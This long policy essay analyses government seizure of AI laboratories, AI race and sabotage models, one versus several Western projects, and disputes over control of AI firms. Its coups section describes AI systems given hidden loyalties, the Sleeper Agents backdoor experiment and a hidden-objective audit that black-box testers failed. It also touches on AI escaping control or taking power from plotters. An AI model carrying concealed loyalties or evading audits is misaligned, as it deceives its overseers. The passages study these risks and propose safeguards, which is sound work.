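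Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. She warned that the majority's reading would force a contractor to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Her worry seems fair, since almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

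The two rulings can coexist because they apply different laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that one government win was enough to make it risky for defence contractors to use Anthropic's models.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major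 cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

### What the dispute settled

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations. That is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, and even Lin agreed that it may. But neither court said that the department could force Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model.

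The technology journalist Kevin Roose worried in March that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation, according to Futurism. But the government took no shares, model weights or staff, and no judge decided how far the Defense Production Act reaches.

The dispute showed that officials can threaten a laboratory with large losses. Anthropic told Lin that the measures, if fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The dispute also showed that officials were reluctant to give up the product. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. News reports from April, cited by Lin, said the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. A government that needs a supplier this much has a motive to take it over, but also a reason to avoid damaging it.

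### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Anthropic's share price moved a lot on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. The table compares the resulting values of the company with the yearly federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at about $200 billion. The values include employees' options and restricted shares, which the $1.1 trillion valuation at the offer price leaves out.

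| Share price | Value of Anthropic | Years of federal research spending |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer) | $1.5 trillion | 7.5 |
| $111.50 (opening) | $2.01 trillion | 10 |
| $97.17 (close) | $1.75 trillion | 9 |

Anthropic's market value fell by more than the annual federal research budget between the opening and the close. Congress could borrow to pay for a takeover instead of using that budget. At 4% interest, borrowing $2.01 trillion would cost about $80 billion a year, and the government would own a fast-growing business in return. But the business also has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

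Congress might try to pay less by taking only the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T share, which carry control but no claim on profits. A court would then have to decide how much control is worth when it comes with no income. Every other shareholder would probably sue as well, arguing that the government had destroyed the value of their shares.

Taking a copy of the weights would also cost the government less than taking over the company. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would owe some compensation for a copy, but it would owe less because the laboratory could keep selling the original.

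Even a temporary takeover could be expensive for the government. The US Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner deserved compensation for the customers it had lost. Two years later the Court made the government bear losses from running a coal mine during the war. A laboratory's customers could switch to a rival faster than the laundry's could, and the laboratory's losses might be thousands of times larger.

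Britain's Parliament has more freedom. When it nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, it told the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support, and the shareholders got nothing. On a single Saturday in April 2025, it passed a law giving ministers the power to direct British Steel's operations without buying the company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law matters for at least one leading laboratory.

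### How a threat changes the price

Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance that the government will take a $2.01 trillion company and pay only half its value. Their expected loss would be a tenth of their money, so the company's market value would fall by about $200 billion. If they trusted the courts to award full compensation, the threat would lower it much less, though they might still worry about staff and customers leaving in the meantime.

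The government could not count on buying at the lower price, because American courts try to ignore changes in a property's value that the planned taking itself has caused. It would be hard, though, to separate the effect of a threat from everything else that moves an AI company's shares.

jhallard expects a threat to do more harm by making it difficult to raise money. A laboratory signs large computing contracts on the assumption that investors will keep paying for its growth. If political risk drives them away, it cannot meet those commitments, and the government has to rescue it or watch it shrink.

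This had not happened to Anthropic by November 2026. Early in the year jhallard put the laboratories' valuations at about 25 times revenue. After nine months of dispute and a defeat in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic closed its first trading day at about 26 times its annualized revenue for the latest quarter. Its shares fell on the morning Michael spoke on CNBC, but they had been falling since the previous day, when the whole market also fell. However, investors had seen the government threaten some of Anthropic's sales, and they apparently gave little weight to proposals to take their shares. They could react quite differently to a seizure bill with a real chance of passing.

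### Keeping the people

A government that took over a laboratory would get its current model, but that model would soon lose much of its value. jhallard expects competitors to overtake it within about three months. The laboratory would have to keep producing new models to stay at the frontier.

Whether a government could take over a laboratory depends on people whose work is hard to write down. According to jhallard, there is no reliable recipe for building a leading model. Researchers choose some training settings partly by guesswork, and it is hard to work out why experiments succeed or disappoint. A few specialists account for much of the difference between a leading laboratory and an average one.

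The essay describes a scenario in which the government compels a laboratory to retrain its model. The new version takes twice as long as usual to produce. Staff work fewer late nights and spend more time protecting themselves from blame. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the reorganisation that follows slows work on unrelated projects. Customers and investors begin to leave, and eventually the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

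The scenario is invented, as jhallard says, but laboratory employees really could leave. The US Constitution bans forced labour, and California, where several leading laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees joining a competitor. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price* cites an estimate that about 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held stakes worth at least $10 million. If the government paid fair compensation for those shares, the employees would have cash instead and could quit even more easily.

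Researchers at other laboratories might also side with the staff. When Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. They were protesting a label, and a seizure would probably provoke a stronger protest.

### Rented machines and foreign offices

If the government took over Anthropic, it would not acquire the data centres the company rents. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other suppliers own most of them and have their own customers to serve. The Korea Times lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the companies that bought shares alongside the public offering, so the government would be asking for help from investors it had just forced to sell their shares.

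Getting computing time from the cloud companies would probably be the easiest part of taking over a laboratory. Computing time is a fairly standard service, and an order to supply the government first would resemble the orders the Defense Production Act was written for. Cloud companies also have a lot of other government business to protect, so they could argue about the price but would have little reason to refuse.

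Assets abroad are harder to secure, because courts generally refuse to recognise a foreign government's seizure of property located in the court's country. Washington could partly avoid this by taking the shares of the American parent company, which would still own its foreign subsidiaries. But the owners might put those subsidiaries out of the government's reach first. In 1981, as France prepared to nationalise the bank Paribas, friendly investors took control of its Swiss subsidiary before the state did. A laboratory's managers could move a copy of the weights abroad much faster than a bank could sell a subsidiary, though export controls might make that a crime.

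Governments of other countries where a laboratory operates could also intervene. Britain can review changes of control over AI companies on national security grounds, and might impose conditions on a US government takeover of a laboratory with researchers in London. Those researchers would be free to resign and join a British employer, regardless of what the US government ordered.

### Whether a seized laboratory would fall behind

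No government has seized a frontier laboratory, so the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's staff nearly left together in 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive. jhallard also points to Meta, which hired researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each but had not returned to the top group by early 2026. Meta's experience suggests that a good team is hard to assemble from talented individuals, but it is weaker evidence of whether an existing team would survive a change of owner.

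Anthropic seems to have coped well with government pressure. It announced Mythos on 7 April, five weeks after Hegseth's designation, with no obvious sign of the slowdown that jhallard predicts. But its employees were then resisting the government together with their managers, whereas after a takeover they would be working for the government.

Whether researchers stayed after a seizure would depend heavily on the reason for it. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project willingly because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and many AI researchers might stay if they thought a war or an imminent catastrophe justified the takeover. If the government took every American laboratory at once, as it did with the main railways, researchers who objected would have few other places to go that had enough chips for frontier work.

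A seized laboratory would keep its models, which can already do much of its programming. jhallard argues that small delays grow because better models help their owner build the next ones sooner. But the models could also help the new owner replace some of the people who left, and this will become easier if models take over more of the research itself.

If a government seized a single laboratory in peacetime, the laboratory would probably lose its lead within a year. If it took over the whole industry during an emergency that most researchers considered serious, the laboratories might keep their lead, at least while the emergency lasted. For some military purposes even an outdated laboratory would be good enough, as jhallard concedes, because armed forces often value reliability above having the newest system. A government with such modest needs could buy a copy of a finished model instead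 of taking over the laboratory.

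## Which arrangement best limits races and seizures of power

Even if a government could take over its country's laboratories without ruining them, doing so might make the world less safe. Competing laboratories may become careless as they race each other. A single owner avoids that race, but there may be nobody able to stop it from seizing power. Researchers have studied races mostly with game theory and seizures of power mostly through scenarios, so there is much more reasoning than evidence on this question.

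### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

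A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams are racing and none knows its own skill or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the cut divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its safety alone.

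With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 2/5, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. A team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
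|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill raises the risk in every row. When every team's skill is known to all, the best team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, a level equal to the lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If it leads by 0.1 and e is 1, it takes only a tenth of full precautions.

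In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now publish test scores within weeks of one another, so their situation is probably closer to the more dangerous cases on the right-hand side of the table than it was then.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 6, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only unskilled teams cut corners on safety in that case, and an unskilled team rarely beats four others.

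### What drives the result

These percentages depend on several assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important assumption is probably that only the first team gets anything. Several laboratories sell similar models today, so coming second is worth a lot, and a company has less reason to gamble on coming first. The assumption fits better if the first laboratory to automate its research could leave everyone else behind.

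The model also treats every precaution as a delay. A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI may need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world at all. That is true of a coding tool that must not delete its customer's files, but less true of tests for whether an AI could help someone make a virus, because most customers would never notice if a laboratory skipped them.

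Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe by working slowly enough, but in reality nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of AI much more capable than people. The model also treats a monopoly as having zero risk, because a team with no rivals would take every precaution. But it counts a working AI as a success whatever its owner does with it, so it leaves out the risk that a sole owner would use the AI to seize power.

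A little evidence suggests that a lead makes a laboratory more careful. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public when it believed it was ahead. But this is only one case, and the company might have done the same if it had believed it was behind.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and agreeing on common aims. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%, almost as much as reducing the number of teams to two, which cuts it to 42%.

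### Whether countries have to race

Companies in one country can merge or obey the same law, but the United States and China have no government above them. Many people conclude that each has to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer holding back together to racing each other.

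The argument for racing depends on the winner gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, and surviving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would endanger the winner too. Its own AI might escape control, or a faction might misuse it. A rival might start a war to prevent the win. Rapid change might break down one social system after another, or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they lost control without any single failure. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others.

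Suppose the danger reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. A country that expects the other to hold back then does better by holding back too (3 rather than 2). It does better by racing only if it expects the other to race (1 rather than 0). Each government would therefore need to convince the other that it will hold back, and announcing that it intends to win would convince the other of the opposite.

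Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. They doubt that China is certain to race, and in 2025 they did not think an AGI race had begun. But they support their ranking of the outcomes with arguments rather than measurements, so a president who thought AI would be easy to control could keep the original value of 4 and go on racing. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard it is to make AI safe, which game theory cannot settle.

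### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states would not let a rival win a race to superintelligence. A state that saw another about to build it would sabotage the project, for example by secretly corrupting its training runs or physically damaging its data centres. Since every state would know this, none would dare try for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they proposed that states agree on how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let one another see into them.

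The case for mutual sabotage starts from the same assumption as the case for racing. As Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the first state with superintelligence could use it to build still better AI and improve its hacking and defences, and so come to dominate the rest. If the advantage were smaller, a rival would have much less reason to risk a war over it.

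The main criticism of the proposal is that its threat isn't believable. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND Corporation commentary, argues that neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons. One of the three repeats this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A threat to start a nuclear war over a training run would be hard to take seriously. Threats of smaller attacks are easier to believe, but such attacks might only delay the project, since its owner could keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

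A state also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that rivals' progress is harder to observe reliably than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show that researchers inside have found a much better training method. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. More openness would reduce these mistakes, although in the race model it also makes competitors cut corners. A LessWrong post, *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, also argues that the threats do not settle into a Nash equilibrium and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

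Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that stabilising measures can turn this temptation into deterrence. This is a good answer to the objection that threatening sabotage is immoral or reckless, but a weaker one to the objection that the sabotage would fail.

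History partly supports the idea, because states do sabotage programmes that frighten them. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran kept its programme going for years after Stuxnet, and unlike China and the United States, it had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

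Clancy and Naugle's 2026 model of two countries competing over AI includes sabotage. Each country tries to expand its own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while degrading the other's. Growth slows when any one of these runs short, so an attacker might do more damage by cutting off a data centre's water or power than by going after its well-guarded computers. The model is a diagram of causes and effects with no measured quantities, and its growth curves are hypotheses. Readers can use it to list things to protect, but not to predict whether fear of attack would make either side hold back.

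If the threat is real, it counts somewhat against a single national project, which would be a clear sign of a bid for dominance and an obvious target.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one centralised project with several competing ones. It is a rough research note, and Forethought describes its conclusions as tentative.

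Merging the Western laboratories would remove most of the racing between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Forethought thinks this benefit is smaller than it looks, because rivals also have reasons to examine each other's models for faults and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and because a government could regulate the worst of the racing without a merger. The argument about regulation looks weaker two years later, since the American government's reviews of new models were still voluntary in late 2026.

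A merged project could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling the West's chips might increase the American lead and leave more time for a pause later. But China might centralise in response, possibly more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans. A merged project might also become more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

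A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and the government's best experts to help. It would also be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might attack it before its defences were ready. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects combined. Forethought expects merging projects to help more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

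For Forethought, the deciding factor is concentration of power. With several projects, outsiders with the right expertise can notice and expose abuses, and competition pushes each company to sell its best models to everyone else. A single project would have neither expert outsiders nor competitors. It would also be closer to the government, if only because several projects would have to share the president's limited time. Officials could require the single project to license its models to many companies, but they could later change their minds, whereas a company facing competitors has to sell its models to survive.

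Forethought therefore guesses that centralising would do more harm than good, and says that anyone confident of the opposite "shouldn't be". It admits that its guess could easily be wrong, because several projects might prove impossible to secure, regulation might fail, or China might be unable to keep up.

The choice also depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape control. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a tenth but add two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. It would remove one point of risk if the risk of losing control started at 10%, and five points if it started at 50%. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, so people who think it is much higher could accept nearly all of the analysis and still want one project.

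Some supporters of merging AI projects into one say it will happen anyway because training is becoming expensive. Forethought replies that rising costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. The leader might still widen its lead once AI did most AI research. To prevent that, a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute.

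Forethought seems to think that how a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. A central project could do only the main training and safety testing, then share its models with competing companies. Or several laboratories could stay independent but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The second design would keep most of the protection against a monopoly while slowing the race, although whoever ran the central body would have a great deal of power.

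### How a small group could seize power

Even dictators have needed other people to drive the tanks, run the ministries and keep the power stations working, and any of those people can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

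Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. They describe three ways it might happen, and a plotter could combine them:

- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Nobody is left to refuse an unlawful order.
- Someone gives AI systems a hidden loyalty. The systems appear to serve the army or the public until the moment comes, and they may pass the loyalty on when they help to build their successors.
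- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning or persuasion. They could run huge numbers of copies, like a secret staff of experts who never leak.

Nobody has seized a country in this way, and today's AI could not replace an army, but researchers have tested parts of the argument. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 another Anthropic-led team gave a model a hidden aim and asked four groups to find it. The three groups with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as an ordinary customer would, failed. The hidden aim was to please the system that scored the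 model's answers, which is much simpler than loyalty to a person, but the result suggests that outside auditors need much more access than customers get.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the paper argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use other people to control it. An AI with its own goals could then more easily take power from them. Plotters who understood this might hesitate, but reckless ones would expose everyone to the risks of both a coup and an AI takeover.

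### Founders, heads of government and joint projects

The founders of a company are best placed to use hidden loyalties and exclusive access. They see a new model before anyone outside does, and at several laboratories they hold enough votes to be very hard to remove. A model can also favour its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had searched for its maker's views when asked for its own, and the company changed the model's instructions. Users could see these searches, but they could not have seen a loyalty that someone had deliberately concealed.

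Davidson and colleagues want laboratories to write rules against helping anyone seize power and to train their models to follow those rules even when company leaders ask them not to. They also want audits for hidden loyalties, security strong enough to stop insiders tampering with a model, and several independent organisations with access to each laboratory's best capabilities. Founders could in principle order staff to make a version without the rules, so an outside body would need to see records of how the company uses its models internally. Because founders start with no army, they would need an extremely powerful model or allies in government before a coup was realistic.

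A head of government who wants to seize power already commands the army and only needs it to obey. The danger is therefore greatest when AI replaces soldiers and officials who might have refused. Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI should follow the law rather than any individual, that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

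These safeguards are hard to reconcile with the appeals court's September 2026 ruling against Anthropic. If training a model to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it, a supplier that trained its model to refuse illegal orders might be excluded from military contracts. A president could also declare an order lawful. Congress could help by requiring such refusals in military AI and letting courts or inspectors, rather than the supplier or the president, decide how to word them.

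In a national project, the people with the best AI and the people who command the army work for the same government. Forethought thinks hidden loyalties would be easier to plant there, since fewer independent experts could find them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give worried staff a formal way to dissent anonymously, through a representative. This protection would weaken as the project succeeded, because a plotter would need far fewer people to cooperate if AI did most of the research.

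A joint project has an advantage here because each member government has its own reasons to check the AI for loyalties that another might have planted. But the members would need to inspect the training data and weights themselves, and the host country's leader could still send troops to the data centre. The remote switches and divided encryption keys in Forethought's plan address that danger, though nobody has tested them against a determined host. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes all of Forethought's work on joint projects as unfinished, with no current plans to continue it.

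For now, a few separately owned laboratories under the same compulsory limits on training and release look safer than one national project. The limits would reduce the pressure to race, and experts at each laboratory could still examine rivals' models for hidden loyalties. This judgment depends on governments passing such limits, which the United States has not done. If they never do, and AI proves very hard to control, a single project would be safer than several that could not stop, provided someone outside it had the power to stop it.

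## What happens when control is divided or disputed

An outsider who can stop a laboratory shares control of it with the owner. Shared control may prevent a reckless release, but it may also keep a useful model off the market or leave nobody able to act in an emergency. Economists and lawyers studied these problems long before advanced AI existed, and three disputes since 2023 show how they arise at AI companies.

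### Gaps in contracts and too many vetoes

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of residual control in papers published in 1986 and 1990. No contract can cover everything, so the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract omits, and anyone else has to bargain with the owner. People who expect to bargain from a weak position invest less beforehand.

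Suppose a laboratory could spend a year adapting its software to one cloud company's chips. If the contract doesn't fix the price after that, the cloud company can raise it, because the laboratory would lose a year's work by moving. A laboratory that foresees this may do less adapting, even though the work would have benefited both companies. Hart and Moore concluded that assets useful only together should have one owner, and that no more than one party should have a veto over any asset.

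Their theory deals with the profits of the people who sign the contract. It doesn't count the harm a dangerous model does to people who never signed, so a veto that discourages investment may still be worth having.

The legal scholar Michael Heller studied what happens when too many people have vetoes. In Moscow in the early 1990s, many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell a shop, lease it, occupy it and collect the rent, so anyone who wanted to open one needed all of them to agree. In 1998 Heller called this a tragedy of the anticommons, the reverse of the problem behind overfishing, where nobody can keep anyone else out.

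A model could go unused if its developer, its cloud host and a government agency could each block its release. That does no harm if the model is dangerous. But it would be very harmful to require all three to agree before anyone could repair or switch off a dangerous model already in use.

### How the number of approvals changes the odds

If three parties must each approve a release, and each independently approves 80% of proposed releases, only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) will pass.

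Now suppose any one of the three can release a dangerous model alone, and each would wrongly do so with probability 0.1. The chance that all three hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the chance of a release is about 0.27.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this second problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Even if everyone means well, the person who most overestimates the benefits of an action is the one who takes it. The more people who can act alone, the more likely one of them will overestimate the benefits enough to act. They suggested that people in this position should talk to one another and often defer to the group's judgment. The curse is worst when nobody can undo the action, as when one of several laboratories with similar models publishes its weights.

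A rule that requires some but not all of the parties to agree can reduce both mistaken approvals of dangerous models and mistaken rejections of safe ones. In the table's example, each of three parties would approve a safe model with probability 0.8 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1.

| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing a safe model | Chance of releasing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
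| Any one | 99% | 27% |
| Any two | 90% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

All of these figures assume that one party's decision does not make another's more or less likely. In practice, the parties may all rely on the same laboratory test report, and if it is wrong, they will probably be wrong together. If they always agreed, every rule in the table would give the same 80% and 10% as a single decision-maker. Adding a reviewer therefore helps much more if the reviewer can run separate tests.

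### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The only reason they announced was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that before the dismissal he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The four had planned in secret because they expected Altman to resist.

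Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI board's formal authority to fire Sam Altman, since OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision just before the public did.

But the employees and Microsoft had more power in practice than the directors. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. Its offer to hire Altman and his colleagues was a serious threat because Microsoft could plausibly have rebuilt much of OpenAI in-house. Even Sutskever, who by then regretted Altman's dismissal, joined the employees who threatened to leave.

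The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days and then agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Microsoft got a non-voting seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

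The directors had every right to remove Altman unilaterally. They might have kept more support if they had explained their reasons and lined up a lasting successor, though with so much money at stake even a good explanation might have failed. Altman still could not return without the board's agreement, and the directors used this to get an investigation and to keep him off the board for almost four months.

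A board would probably find it easier to delay a model than to dismiss a popular chief executive, because employees are less likely to resign over a late product.

### Who declares that AGI has arrived

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI long depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which neither company could define precisely. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board was to decide when the company had built it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later changes.

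| Terms | Who or what decided that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel of experts | Exclusive rights, payments from OpenAI, access to research methods |
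| April 2026 | No test announced | Payments run until 2030 and the licence until 2032, regardless of AGI |

Under the original terms, OpenAI's board would have decided whether its own company had built AGI and could therefore stop sharing new technology with Microsoft. Economists would call AGI hard to verify, because both companies might recognise it but neither could easily prove to a judge that it had been built. The profit test seems more exact, but it measures earnings rather than ability. A system could do most people's jobs and still earn little because competitors sold equally good ones.

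The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI gave an outside panel the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft (2025) did not explain who would appoint the panel when it announced the agreement. The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose from the panel's decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies had negotiated for months because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Contracts that divide control in this way can cause deadlock. That summer, OpenAI's attempt to buy the coding company Windsurf reportedly collapsed partly because OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology, as their contract would have allowed.

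In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the disputed AGI trigger in their contract with dates and a cap on total payments, which OpenAI (2026) described as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, so OpenAI could sell all its products through other cloud companies. Willison concluded from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said on 3 September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", which supports Willison's reading. The quotation comes from Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which relays a report by Axios. The companies have not published the full contract, and the April announcement does not mention the research methods that the panel's verdict once affected.

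Brockman also said of AGI that day, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Under the earlier terms, this could have started a costly dispute. Infobae reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September 2026, a figure that does not separate OpenAI's revenue-share payments from its cloud bills.

Dates and payment limits were a good way to settle an argument about money. But the original clause also had a public purpose, which was to keep AGI out of an investor's commercial licence. The companies bargained that protection away, although people outside them also had an interest in it.

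### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had formal authority to release its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did so on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company test those safeguards for thousands of hours.

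Researchers at Amazon then found a way round one of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, using accounts by people involved on several sides. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that other laboratories' models were also a worry. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the fault or withdraw the models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then barred foreign nationals from both models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them worldwide.

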